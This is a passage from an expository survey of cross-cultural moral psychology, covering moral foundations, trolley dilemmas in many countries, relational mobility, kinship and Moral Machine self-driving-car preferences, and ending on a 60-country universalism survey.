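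Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), split fairness into equality, meaning equal shares, and proportionality, meaning rewards that match what people contribute. In their new questionnaire, people rated from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements described them, such as that chastity is an important virtue. The project covered 25 populations, and its main comparison included 3,902 people in 19 countries. Purity scores averaged 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland. Across the countries, people scored higher on purity the more their society differed culturally from the United States, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlations for the other five moral foundations were between 0.15 and 0.25.

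Purity was the one foundation whose scores could not safely be compared between countries, so the purity result supports Shweder less strongly than it seems to. In a statistical measure of how people in each country answered the purity items, almost 40 per cent of the values differed between countries, well above the 25 per cent that researchers usually tolerate. The most problematic item was the statement that people should treat the body like a temple. The other scores may also have a problem. Agreement always counts in favour of a foundation, so people who tend to agree with statements, or to choose high numbers, will seem more moral on every foundation. Japan had the lowest average of all 19 countries on five of the six foundations, including care. Japanese participants may care less about suffering than those in the other countries, but they may simply have avoided the top of the scale.

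A better reason to think that culture affects the structure of morality is that the foundations grouped differently from country to country. In the United States, people who valued care also tended to value equality, and the remaining foundations formed a second group. Of the 19 countries, only Ireland and New Zealand showed much the same division. In most of the others, Atari and colleagues found a single group.

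### Intentions and accidents

If culture shapes moral principles, it might even affect how much people care whether a harm was intended. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked 322 people in ten societies to judge harmful acts that were either deliberate or accidental. The acts were stealing a shopping bag, hitting someone, poisoning a community's water supply and eating a forbidden food. Overall, people judged the deliberate acts about five times as severely as the accidental ones, according to Live Science's *Right or Wrong?*.

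But societies differed widely around this average. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a Ukrainian village. They mattered much less on the Fijian island of Yasawa and among two African peoples, the Hadza and the Himba. Both African peoples rated poisoning the water as close to the worst possible, whether or not it was deliberate. Everywhere, people excused someone who acted in self-defence, or who knocked another person down to reach water for putting out a fire. Insanity and mistaken beliefs counted as excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but not on Yasawa.

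The Hadza and the Himba may still have considered states of mind when they judged the poisoning case. Some respondents said people should not be so careless, which is a judgement about how the person behaved before the accident. Where many people depend on one source of water, it makes sense to demand great care from everyone. The samples were also small, with about 30 people per society.

*Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019) gives stronger evidence that culture forms moral judgement. It reports that people on the island of Yasawa, who consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking, judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers first led them to think about thoughts instead of actions, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. The islanders could evidently consider intentions but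 did not normally give them priority. This finding supports a version of each view, since it suggests that people share an ability to consider intentions and that local norms affect when they use it.

### Learning and punishment

The simplest explanation of how norms become intuitions is that children copy the people around them. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied sharing in eight societies. A society's beliefs about the right way to share predicted how generous its adults were. In middle childhood, children in all eight societies became more responsive to norms the researchers had just introduced, and at about the same age their sharing began to differ between societies. The ability to learn norms seems to develop in much the same way everywhere, although the norms differ. However,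 the study measured behaviour, and a child can share because others expect it without thinking it wrong to refuse.

Punishment could keep a norm in place after people have learned it. Suppose that following a rule costs someone an amount c, and that breaking it brings a penalty p with probability q. Following the rule then pays whenever

q × p > c.

This inequality does not depend on what the rule requires. Enough disapproval could sustain a ban on leaving a child alone for a moment just as well as a ban on theft, and two similar societies could settle on opposite rules.

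Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, apply similar reasoning to moral feelings. People risk making enemies if they condemn an act their community accepts, and risk their reputations if they fail to condemn one it forbids. They therefore benefit from adjusting their feelings to local opinion, especially that of respected leaders. The researchers tested this with 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles, who rated wrongs such as theft and wife-beating from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good). When told that local leaders had said such acts were "not bad", participants gave higher ratings, with the average rising from 2.01 to 2.38 in Seoul and from 1.98 to 2.43 in Los Angeles.

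The shift was in the predicted direction in both cities, but it was small, and people still thought the acts were very bad. Imagining one announcement is a weak substitute for growing up among people who approve of an act. The earlier study of seven societies by Fessler and colleagues found a clear effect of leaders' approval in only four.

*Moral lives across cultures* stresses that people also argue about the norms they grow up with, resist them and sometimes change them. Punishment may hide this disagreement, because an observer may see only that people comply.

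### Kinship

Learning and punishment can explain why norms last, but not why one society came to have different norms from another. Joseph Henrich and the economist Benjamin Enke look for part of the answer in family structure. People who live among their relatives, marry cousins and depend on their clan for land, work and protection benefit from being loyal to the clan and protecting its honour. Small families living among strangers need rules that apply to everyone.

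In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, Enke (2019) used ethnographic records to measure how close-knit a people's extended families traditionally were. Descendants of peoples with close-knit families tended to place more weight on revenge, shame, purity and loyalty to their group, while descendants of peoples with looser family ties tended to emphasise guilt and rules that apply to everybody. Enke has since worked on a 60-country survey of universalism, the tendency to give strangers the same weight as one's own group.

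Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Henrich and colleagues (2019) trace some of this difference to the medieval Western Church, which weakened clans by banning marriage between cousins. In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, they report that people in places with longer exposure to the Church are on average more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. In one question they use, a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, and the only witness is a friend in the passenger seat, who could help the driver by lying in court about the speed. Henrich writes in his own book that over 90 per cent of managers in Canada, Switzerland and the United States would refuse to lie, whereas most in Nepal, Venezuela and South Korea would help the driver.

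Any effect of weak clans is hard to isolate because countries that have them also tend to have reliable courts and police, which reduce people's need for loyal friends. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so they are not fully independent evidence. Schulz and colleagues partly address these problems by comparing regions within European countries, and children of immigrants who grew up in the same country. The differences persisted, which suggests that families pass on some of them. But immigrants' children may also inherit religion and wealth from their parents, and the Church did not choose at random where to expand. Some researchers also connect verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas with relational mobility, meaning how easily people can leave old relationships and form new ones.

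### Strict and loose norms

The psychologist Michele Gelfand studies how strictly people enforce norms, whatever the norms require. In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), Gelfand, Raver and colleagues asked 6,823 people in 33 nations whether their country had many social norms and whether others reacted strongly to breaches. They also asked how appropriate it was to do things like laugh, argue or eat in settings such as a library or a funeral. Pakistan, Malaysia and India were the tightest, and Ukraine, Estonia and Hungary were among the loosest. Nations with a history of invasion, disease, natural disasters or scarce resources tended to be tighter. Gelfand argues that groups under threat have to coordinate to survive, so they tolerate less deviation.

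People in a tight society would then be quicker to condemn a parent who departs from local practice on child safety, but the practice itself could vary. One tight society could insist that a seven-year-old walk to school alone, and another that an adult go along. The evidence for the role of threats is correlational, drawn from 33 countries, and many of the questions concerned manners more than morality. Tightness also does not fit the interviews about flags and dogs particularly well. Gelfand's survey rated Brazil as looser than the United States, yet children in Recife were much more ready than children in Philadelphia to condemn a foreign custom. The comparison is rough, since Recife is one city and the studies took place many years apart.

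### Which dangers people blame on someone

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argue that societies choose which dangers to worry about because no group can guard against them all. They say people pay most attention to dangers they can blame on someone who threatens their way of life. The Lele of central Africa, for example, suffered from fever, tuberculosis, leprosy and many other diseases, but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they attributed to wrongdoing, often by a powerful elder. Douglas and Wildavsky accept that the dangers are real, but argue that culture influences which misfortunes people blame on someone.

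If people's values affect their beliefs about risk, Turiel's way of separating the two becomes much harder to apply. Someone who thinks mothers belong at home might sincerely overestimate the danger to a child whose mother is at work. In experiments on how people judge parents who leave children alone, disapproval of the parent led people to see more danger, which suggests that something like this does happen.

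Surveys give this view some further support. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, found that Americans who favoured hierarchy and individual self-reliance worried less about guns and pollution than those who favoured equality and community. But Lennart Sjöberg (1997), in *Explaining Risk Perception*, found that people's scores on such cultural outlooks explained only about 5 to 10 per cent of the differences in how risky they thought things were.

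Sjöberg compared individuals within modern Western countries, but Douglas and Wildavsky were also writing about whole societies. Their claim about societies is harder to test, because once researchers know which danger a society fears most, they can usually find some institution that the fear seems to protect. In a convincing test, researchers would have to predict the danger from the society's institutions before finding out what it was.

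## Sacrificing one person to save several

Trolley cases are a good first test of the two views because researchers have put almost the same few stories to people in dozens of countries. Awad and colleagues used three of them. In Switch, the original case, the man can divert the boxcar from five people to one on a side track. In Footbridge, he stands on a bridge over the track next to a large person whose body would slow the boxcar enough to save the five. He is too light to do this himself, so he can save them only by pushing the other person off. Loop is like Switch, except that the side track curves back towards the five, so the boxcar would still reach them if it did not hit the one person on the loop and stop.

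Switch and Footbridge differ in two ways. The death is a side effect in Switch but a means in Footbridge, which is the distinction behind the doctrine of double effect. Footbridge also involves personal force, because the man has to move the victim with his own muscles. In Loop, the man uses no personal force and the death seems to be a means, although many people find it hard to say whether he intends the death or merely foresees it.

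| Case | Death is a means of saving the five | Personal force | Accept the sacrifice (average of 42 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Arguably | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% |

### The same order in 42 countries

The percentages come from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, who answered all three questions in random order. Each question was about what the man should do, so the answers are moral judgements. In all 42 countries, more people accepted the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge.

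Earlier studies had found the gap between Switch and Footbridge in at least 30 countries, but the gap between Switch and Loop is smaller and takes larger samples to detect. The Many Labs 2 project tested for it in 19 countries and found a statistically significant difference in only 11. In two countries the difference went the other way, though only about 39 people there answered each question. Awad and colleagues included only countries with at least 200 respondents and found no exceptions.

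The order describes each country's acceptance rates, not each person's judgements. If 81 per cent of people accept the sacrifice in Switch and 51 per cent accept it in Footbridge, then at least 30 per cent must accept the first and reject the second. The other 70 per cent could give the same answer to both. So some people in every country distinguish between the cases strongly enough to change their answer, but most people in a country might not.

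The drop from Switch to Loop also varied less between countries than the drop from Loop to Footbridge. Chance differences between countries should shrink as samples grow. The differences in the drop from Switch to Loop did shrink, which suggests that people everywhere see about the same small difference between the two cases. The drop from Loop to Footbridge was about twice as large, and it still varied widely among countries with large samples. Awad and colleagues conclude that culture strongly influences how people respond to Footbridge.

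Countries also differed in how readily people accepted sacrifice overall. Americans accepted it much more often than Chinese or Japanese respondents, as earlier studies had found. But the United States is among the most accepting Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least accepting Asian ones, so researchers who compared only these countries probably exaggerated the difference between East and West. Within Asia, acceptance was highest in Vietnam and lowest in China.

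The averages are probably too high for whole populations. Other research has found that people born after 1990 accept sacrifices like the one in Footbridge more often than older people do, and about a third of the website's visitors were young, college-educated men.

### Relational mobility

Awad and colleagues tried to explain these differences by relational mobility, the ease with which people can replace friends and partners. Schug, Yuki and Maddux, in *Relational Mobility Explains Between- and Within-Culture Differences in Self-Disclosure to Close Friends*, found that Japanese participants told a close friend less about themselves than Americans did, and that this difference was linked to how much relational mobility participants saw around them. People have more reason to be careful about what they reveal when friends are hard to replace.

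Researchers had measured relational mobility in 23 of the 42 countries. Across these, its correlation with accepting the sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, all high for a study of this kind. The Switch figure means differences in relational mobility could statistically account for about 45 per cent of the variation between countries (0.67 squared). The link remained when the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity.

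The proposed explanation is reputation. In several studies, people trusted someone less, and were less willing to choose them as a partner, after learning that the person would sacrifice one to save several. Someone who loses a friend over this opinion can find another fairly easily in a society with high relational mobility, but not in one where people keep the same partners for life. People in less mobile societies may therefore keep the opinion to themselves. Awad and colleagues also suggest that this pressure could change what people think, until they no longer consider the sacrifice.

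Awad and colleagues also raised the opposite prediction, which would have been reasonable, but their correlations count against it. People who choose their partners freely also compete to be chosen, so an opinion that makes them look untrustworthy might harm them more than it would harm people with less choice.

However, the pattern comes mostly from Asia. Among the Asian countries, the correlations were 0.95 for Switch, 0.83 for Loop and 0.93 for Footbridge. The other countries mostly had both high relational mobility and high acceptance. The significance levels reported for the Asian correlations match a sample of only six countries. With so few, any other characteristic that ranked them in a similar order would appear to explain their answers equally well.

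### Do people distrust those who would sacrifice?

When Awad and colleagues proposed their explanation, researchers had shown the loss of trust only in Western samples, where relational mobility is high. Even there, the loss of trust depends on the case. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reports a pilot study in which people trusted someone who refused to push the man off the footbridge more than someone who would push him. In a story about flooding a small town to save a larger one, they preferred the person who would make the sacrifice.

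In the main study, 930 North Americans played a series of trust games. In each game, the player received ten credits and could give any number of them to a partner. Those credits tripled, and the partner could then return any number of them. Before deciding, the player learned how the partner had answered a sacrificial dilemma. Details of the dilemma had some influence on trust, but the player's own opinion mattered much more. Whether they accepted or rejected the sacrifice, players favoured partners who agreed with them.

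The reputational explanation has a problem if people mostly trust those who agree with them. Accepting the sacrifice in Switch should then not harm a person's reputation wherever the majority accepts it, and on average 81 per cent do. Fear of losing friends would push people towards the views of those around them. That could explain why the members of a society agree with one another, but not why they agree in rejecting sacrifice.

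Accepting a sacrifice may also improve a person's reputation in some respects. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people associate refusing the sacrifice with warmth and accepting it with competence, so how much accepting it harms a person's reputation could depend on what others want from a partner. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, players expected those who refused to be more trustworthy in an economic game, but they turned out to be no more trustworthy than those who accepted. This is consistent with the reputational explanation, which requires only that other people believe those who refuse are more trustworthy.

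Some evidence from Japan fits the explanation better. When researchers gave a trolley story to Americans and Japanese, the two groups rated acting as similarly moral. But among those who judged it right, the Japanese were less inclined to act themselves and expected a less positive reaction from others. This reluctance was associated with lower relational mobility. If this holds more widely, relational mobility may affect what people are willing to do, or to say in public, more than what they judge to be right.

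### Means and personal force in 45 countries

Comparing Switch with Footbridge cannot show whether people object to using someone as a means or to pushing someone, because both features change at once. *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in 45 countries that separated the two by repeating American experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues. In one version, a switch opens a trapdoor under the man on the footbridge, so his death is still a means but nobody pushes him. In another, the agent pushes him off with a pole.

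Each participant rated one version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), then rated a similar story about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea. The researchers grouped the countries into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters, which an earlier study had derived from answers about self-driving cars.

Participants in all three clusters judged the sacrifice less acceptable when it required personal force, and also when the death was a means of saving the others. Both effects appeared in the trolley stories and the speedboat stories. There was no detectable difference between pushing with bare hands and pushing with a pole. The reluctance that some studies attributed to physical contact may therefore have been a reluctance to use force.

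The evidence was less certain for a third effect, reported earlier by Greene and colleagues, in which the two features reinforce each other, so that people object to harm as a means especially when it also takes personal force. Bago and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. They decided in advance to treat a factor above 10 as strong evidence for the effect, below 0.1 as strong evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. For the trolley story, the factor was about 150 billion in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern.

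The Southern and Eastern results do not show that the effect is absent there. The researchers planned for 1,800 participants in each cluster but had only 690 in the South after exclusions. They excluded about 81 per cent of the 27,502 people who finished the survey, for reasons such as failing attention checks or already knowing about trolley problems. When the researchers included everyone, they found strong evidence for the effect in the Eastern cluster too, but only in the trolley story. The speedboat story was originally written for Americans, and participants in the East and South more often reported finding the dilemmas confusing.

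Bago and colleagues also tested collectivism, a popular explanation of the difference between East and West. They expected people in collectivist societies, who think of themselves mainly as members of a group, to object more strongly to personal force and to harm as a means. Their planned tests did not clearly support this. They also found no evidence that people in more collectivist countries accepted sacrifice less often in general. They did not measure relational mobility, so it remains a possible explanation.

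In the same study, ratings of the trolley stories had correlations of 0.40 to 0.45 with a questionnaire measure of general willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others, but only 0.05 to 0.20 with a measure of impartial concern for everyone's welfare. People who accept sacrifice more readily may be less troubled by causing harm, rather than more concerned about the five strangers. Trolley answers are therefore not good evidence that Americans are more impartial than the Chinese.

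In *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures*, Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana (2025) combined two datasets covering 57 samples from 23 countries to look for other cultural characteristics that influence the effect of personal force. Personal force again made sacrifice less acceptable overall, but it mattered less in cultures that scored higher on mastery (valuing ambition and control over one's surroundings), dynamic externality (a belief in outside powers such as fate combined with a belief that effort pays) or tightness of norms.

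The smaller effect of force in tighter cultures may arise because people with strict norms reject the switch almost as firmly as they reject pushing someone off a bridge. It does not necessarily mean that they accept the push more readily. Testing several cultural measures on 23 countries can also produce a few associations by chance, so these findings need to be repeated on new data.

### English and Chinese participants

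If people in some societies are more careful about their reputations, researchers should ask them what they think others would accept. A team at University College London did this in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), giving versions of Switch and Footbridge to 94 English and 94 Chinese participants in their own languages. Participants first estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, and then how likely they themselves would be to carry it out.

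Both the English and the Chinese participants favoured the sacrifice more in Switch than in Footbridge. Both groups also said they were less likely to act than their estimates of other people's approval would suggest. The groups gave similar estimates of how many others would approve, but the Chinese participants were less willing to act. When the two questions were considered together, the groups differed in Switch but not clearly in Footbridge. These differences were small, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.075).

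The researchers suggest that the Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove. This is close to the idea behind relational mobility, in which the same amount of disapproval has worse consequences in some societies than in others. But the researchers did not measure how much participants cared about disapproval or ask for their own moral judgements. In an earlier study by Natalie Gold and colleagues, the most common reason Chinese participants gave for leaving the switch alone was that they had no right to intervene. They may have said this because they feared blame, as the London team suggests, or because they believed it, which would be a moral view about who may decide that another person will die.

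It is also unclear whether culture matters more in Switch than in Footbridge. An older survey by Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö found that 81 per cent of Americans and 52 per cent of Chinese would act in Switch, compared with 39 and 22 per cent in Footbridge. The gap is 29 percentage points in Switch and 17 in Footbridge, but the proportional difference is larger in Footbridge, where the Chinese figure is 44 per cent lower than the American one, compared with 36 per cent lower in Switch.

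The London team explained the difference between the groups in Switch using Greene's theory that people reject the push because of a quick emotional reaction, but think more deliberately about the switch. They propose that many Chinese participants reacted emotionally to both cases. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found that 52.9 per cent of Japanese students chose the sacrifice when they answered intuitively, and that fewer did so after deliberation or group discussion. This complicates the London team's account, because Greene's theory associates deliberation with accepting the sacrifice. Perhaps the students thought more about responsibility and other people's reactions when they had time.

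The London study also included stories in which the people on the track would suffer severe but not life-changing injuries instead of dying. This made no detectable difference in either group. Mikhail's theory of moral grammar predicts this result, because the grammar forbids battery as well as homicide and the structure of the act stays the same. The result modestly supports the theory, although two samples of 94 people could easily have missed a small effect.

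### Maya, Yali and Nicaraguan villagers

Most participants in the studies of 42 and 45 countries were educated internet users. They may have more in common with one another than with farmers in their own countries, so research in small rural communities is a harder test of whether a distinction is universal.

Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser (2010) studied a rural Maya community. Like people elsewhere, the villagers thought it worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. The researchers also asked about a truck speeding towards five pedestrians. In one version, a bystander says nothing as a man walks into the truck's path. In the other, the bystander calls a man over from across the road, so that he steps in front of the truck. Western respondents usually judge harm by action to be worse than harm by omission, but the villagers judged the two about equally bad.

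According to The Psychologist, Abarbanell and Hauser thought the close ties and obligations between villagers probably explained this finding. If everyone has a duty to look out for one another, someone who fails to shout a warning has broken it. The researchers concluded that some moral distinctions might hold in all cultures, while others depend on how a society is organised.

Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues (2020) later found that Yali farmers in Papua, Indonesia, were unusually unwilling to sacrifice one man for five. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) found that Mayangna and Miskito villagers in Nicaragua were unusually willing to do so.

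Fear of revenge may explain the Yali refusals. Among the Yali, a killing can lead the victim's relatives to kill in return. Someone who diverts a falling tree or a trolley onto one man might start a feud, whereas nobody is to blame if an accident kills five. The Yali may have thought that not intervening would be safer for themselves, or would even save more lives in the end. If so, their answers reflect different expectations about the consequences, and not necessarily a different view of when killing is right.

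Winking and Koster used the usual trolley stories and added a version about stampeding cattle. A man can close a gate, which sends the herd towards one person instead of five, or he can push someone off a fence into the herd's path. In the first of two studies, about 94 per cent of 95 villagers said they would flip the switch, and 78 per cent said they would push the man off the bridge. In the cattle stories, 94 per cent would close the gate and 62 per cent would push the man off the fence. With one exception, these rates were higher than those for comparable cases in any of the 42 countries.

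In the second study, 120 villagers rated the same acts from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Flipping the switch averaged 3.70 and pushing the man off the bridge 3.64, which is almost the same. Closing the gate averaged 3.68 and pushing the man off the fence 3.44, a gap that could have arisen by chance. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a medium-sized gap. So the villagers distinguished clearly between closing the gate and pushing the man when they said what they would do, but hardly at all when they judged what someone else had done. Like the Maya, they drew no clear distinction between action and omission, though they rated both as good rather than bad.

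Among villagers who took part in two rounds of the first study, refusals rose from 8.5 per cent to 27.7 per cent. Even so, the villagers' comments suggest that they understood the stories and accepted the sacrifice because it saved lives. Nearly three quarters of the comments in the second study mentioned how many people would live or die. Some villagers thought about the consequences for the community, such as the work of burying five people or the children who would lose their fathers. Winking and Koster suggest that people who live with illness, violence and little to fall back on when things go wrong may need to make such trade-offs more often.

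These results also make it harder to treat relational mobility as a general explanation. People in the Nicaraguan village depend heavily on one another and expect one another to follow norms. Nobody measured relational mobility there, but it is probably low. That should have led the villagers to reject the sacrifice, but they accepted it more than almost anyone else. Perhaps a villager has nothing to fear from accepting it because the neighbours accept it too, but then something other than relational mobility must explain why the neighbours accept it.

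### What the trolley evidence supports

The best support for the shared-core view comes from comparing different kinds of sacrifice. No country reversed the order of the three cases, and harm as a means and personal force both made sacrifice less acceptable in all three of Bago and colleagues' clusters. It is very unlikely that so many cultures arrived at the same distinctions by coincidence. Borrowing seems unlikely too, because few people anywhere have heard of the doctrine of double effect, and the Maya villagers also objected more to harm as a means. The ratings from Nicaragua are the main exception, though even there the small differences were in the usual direction.

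However, the evidence supports a smaller universal core than defenders of moral grammar proposed. They expected people everywhere to judge actions worse than omissions, but neither the Maya nor the Nicaraguan villagers did. This principle may not be part of the grammar, or it may be a part that culture can change. Abarbanell and Hauser accepted something like the second explanation, but only after seeing the results.

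The large differences in how readily people accept sacrifice are better evidence for the cultural-shaping view. The studies do not rule out the reply, open to defenders of a shared core, that everyone recognises the same reasons for and against and merely weighs them differently. But if the objection to pushing a man off a bridge is strong in one place and barely affects people's ratings in another, the shared principle explains rather little about what people there judge to be right. Researchers do not yet have a good explanation of why the weights differ. Collectivism has failed its main test so far, and the evidence for relational mobility comes largely from six Asian countries.

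Trolley stories usually say little about the people on the track, which may hide some cultural differences. Winking and Koster later discussed their findings with three men and one woman from the village, who agreed that people should always choose the option that saves the most lives. But they said they would not close the gate if the one person on the other side were a woman.

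## Whose life or interests may be put first

The Nicaraguan villagers who refused to send the cattle towards a woman evidently thought that her sex was relevant to who should live. Many people would say it is irrelevant. People have similar disputes about whether age, health and wealth are relevant.

People can agree that kinship or sex makes no difference to a person's worth or ability and still disagree about whether to put someone first. A mother may think her daughter's life is worth no more than any other child's, yet feel entitled to save her daughter first. Whether she is right depends on what loyalty can justify. A company director may consider men and women equally able to lead, yet want to favour women for some years because the company used to turn them away. The fairness of that policy depends on whether past disadvantage can justify preference now. A society could be strict about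 one of these questions and relaxed about another, so evidence about one does not settle the others.

### Nine features in the Moral Machine

The largest body of evidence about relevance comes from the Moral Machine, a website where about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions between June 2016 and December 2017. Visitors saw pictures of two outcomes and clicked on one to answer "What should the self-driving car do?" In each outcome, the car killed one group of up to five characters and spared another.

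Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and there were two each about sex, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives. In every dilemma, Awad and colleagues also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In the analysis of status, visitors spared executives more often than homeless people. Awad and colleagues stress that they do not endorse valuing some people above others.

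The researchers also compared each type of character with an ordinary adult, using cases with a single character on each side. Visitors were most inclined to spare a baby in a pushchair, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than for an adult. Criminals ranked below dogs. Old people ranked below ordinary adults and even below homeless people, so the large average marginal component effect (AMCE) for youth, 0.49, reflects both a priority for children and a low priority for the old.

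Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. The strength of preferences differed somewhat between men and women, older and younger visitors, and religious and non-religious visitors, but the average preferences of all these groups went in the same direction. Older visitors also spared the young more often than the old, so the priority for youth did not come only from young visitors favouring their own age group.

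### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated all nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They rescaled these figures to show how far each country was above or below the average. A computer program then grouped the countries by repeatedly merging those with the most similar preferences. The researchers identified three large groups, which the 45-country trolley study later used as well.

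The Western group contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group combines Latin America with France and some places under French influence, so the names are only approximate. The same groups appeared when the researchers analysed only visitors who relied on the pictures and did not open the written descriptions, so translation probably does not explain the grouping.

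| Preference, from strongest to weakest worldwide | How the three groups of countries differed |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Much weaker in the Southern group |
| More lives over fewer | Some difference |
| Young over old | Weakest in the Eastern group, strongest in the Southern |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | About the same in all three |
| Executives over homeless people | Weakest in the Eastern group, strongest in the Southern |
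| Fit people over large people | Strongest in the Southern group |
| Women over men | Strongest in the Southern group |
| Pedestrians over passengers | About the same in all three |
| Staying on course over swerving | Some difference |

People sometimes take these results to mean that Eastern countries would rather save the old. That is a mistake, and the rescaling makes it easy to commit. Suppose that the average AMCE for youth across countries is 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that one country has an AMCE of 0.39. Its rescaled score is

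(0.39 − 0.49) / 0.05 = −2.

The Eastern group still preferred to spare the young, but less strongly than other groups did. In a country with an AMCE of 0.39, people spared the young 69.5 per cent of the time. On a chart where zero means "average", this weaker preference can look like a strong preference for the old.

Some preferences also varied with a country's wealth, institutions and values. People in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives (a correlation of 0.50 across 87 countries) and for saving the young (0.43). Awad and colleagues link the weaker preference for the young in collectivist countries to those cultures' emphasis on respect for older people. The finding about saving more lives seems to conflict with the 45-country trolley study, which found no evidence that people in collectivist countries were less willing to sacrifice one person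 for several. However, many of the car dilemmas did not involve using anyone as a means to save others, so the two studies may have measured different things.

In countries with a stronger rule of law, people gave more priority to pedestrians who crossed legally (0.30). The researchers suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions are more used to seeing others break rules. The preference for women was stronger in countries where women had better prospects of health and survival relative to men (0.29). In countries with greater income inequality, visitors favoured executives over homeless people more strongly (0.41). Living with inequality might teach people to value the rich more, or people who care little about equality may tolerate both unequal incomes and unequal treatment.

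Another international study gives some reason to doubt that income inequality as such narrows people's moral concern. In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues asked 6,665 people at universities in 39 countries how much moral concern they had for 30 beings and things, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals and plants. Participants showed less concern overall if they trusted other people less, thought that society was breaking down or perceived more inequality, but their concern was unrelated to official figures for their country's income inequality. Perhaps inequality matters only when people notice it. The two studies do not directly conflict, though, because someone can care a great deal about homeless people and still save the executive when forced to choose.

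The three groups are similar in roughly the ways the shared-core view predicts, and they seem to differ more in how much weight they give to principles than in which principles they hold. But people can have the same preference for different reasons. One visitor may spare a child because the child has more years ahead, and another because he thinks the old have a duty to give way to the young.

### When equal treatment is an option

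Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that age, sex or status should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this forced choice produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. In several studies with a revised method, they found that people overwhelmingly wanted self-driving cars to treat human lives equally, regardless of sex, age or status.

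A simple calculation shows what would have to be true for both findings to hold. Suppose that a share e of visitors wanted equal treatment and therefore chose at random, while everybody else always spared the young. Random choices contribute nothing to the AMCE, so

AMCE of youth = 1 − e.

An AMCE of 0.49 then gives e = 0.51. If some of the other visitors sometimes spared the old, e would be even smaller. So if far more than half of visitors wanted equal treatment, many of them must have tended to spare the young when they had to choose. That is quite possible, since a person can think that a car should have no rule about age and still find the death of a child more tragic.

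According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, a news report on the exchange, the Moral Machine team did not dismiss these findings but replied that people's answers depend on how researchers word the equality option. Most people will like the idea of treating the lives of children and elderly people equally, but they may like the same policy less if asked whether a car should be as likely to kill a six-year-old as a ninety-year-old.

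The reply shows that offering equal treatment does not make a survey neutral. It does not support the stronger claim that most people want cars to choose by age, because the Moral Machine had no option for saying that cars should ignore age. Bigman and Gray's objection is strongest for sex, fitness and status, where the preferences were weaker and equal treatment is an obvious alternative. It applies much less to the preference for saving more lives.

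The objection also affects comparisons between countries. If more people in one country want equal treatment and choose at random, that country will have a lower AMCE for youth, even if nobody there values the old more highly. The weaker preference for the young in the Eastern group could reflect respect for elders, as Awad and colleagues suggest, or a belief, more common there, that age should not count. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to offer equal treatment as an option in many countries.

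### Money for relatives, compatriots and strangers

The Moral Machine did not vary whether visitors knew or were related to the characters, so it provides little evidence about loyalty. Philosophers and politicians disagree about whether people owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote in 1981 that people were beginning to recognise obligations to all human beings. John Rawls argued that people who cooperate under fair institutions owe one another something they do not owe foreigners. In 2016 the British prime minister Theresa May said that anyone who claimed to be a citizen of the world was "a citizen of nowhere".

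*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports a survey in 60 countries. The polling company Gallup interviewed nationally representative samples totalling 63,788 people, mostly by telephone. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. In two of the questions, one recipient was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the respondent's religion or ethnic background, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In a third question, one recipient was a stranger from the respondent's own country and the other was a stranger from anywhere in the world.

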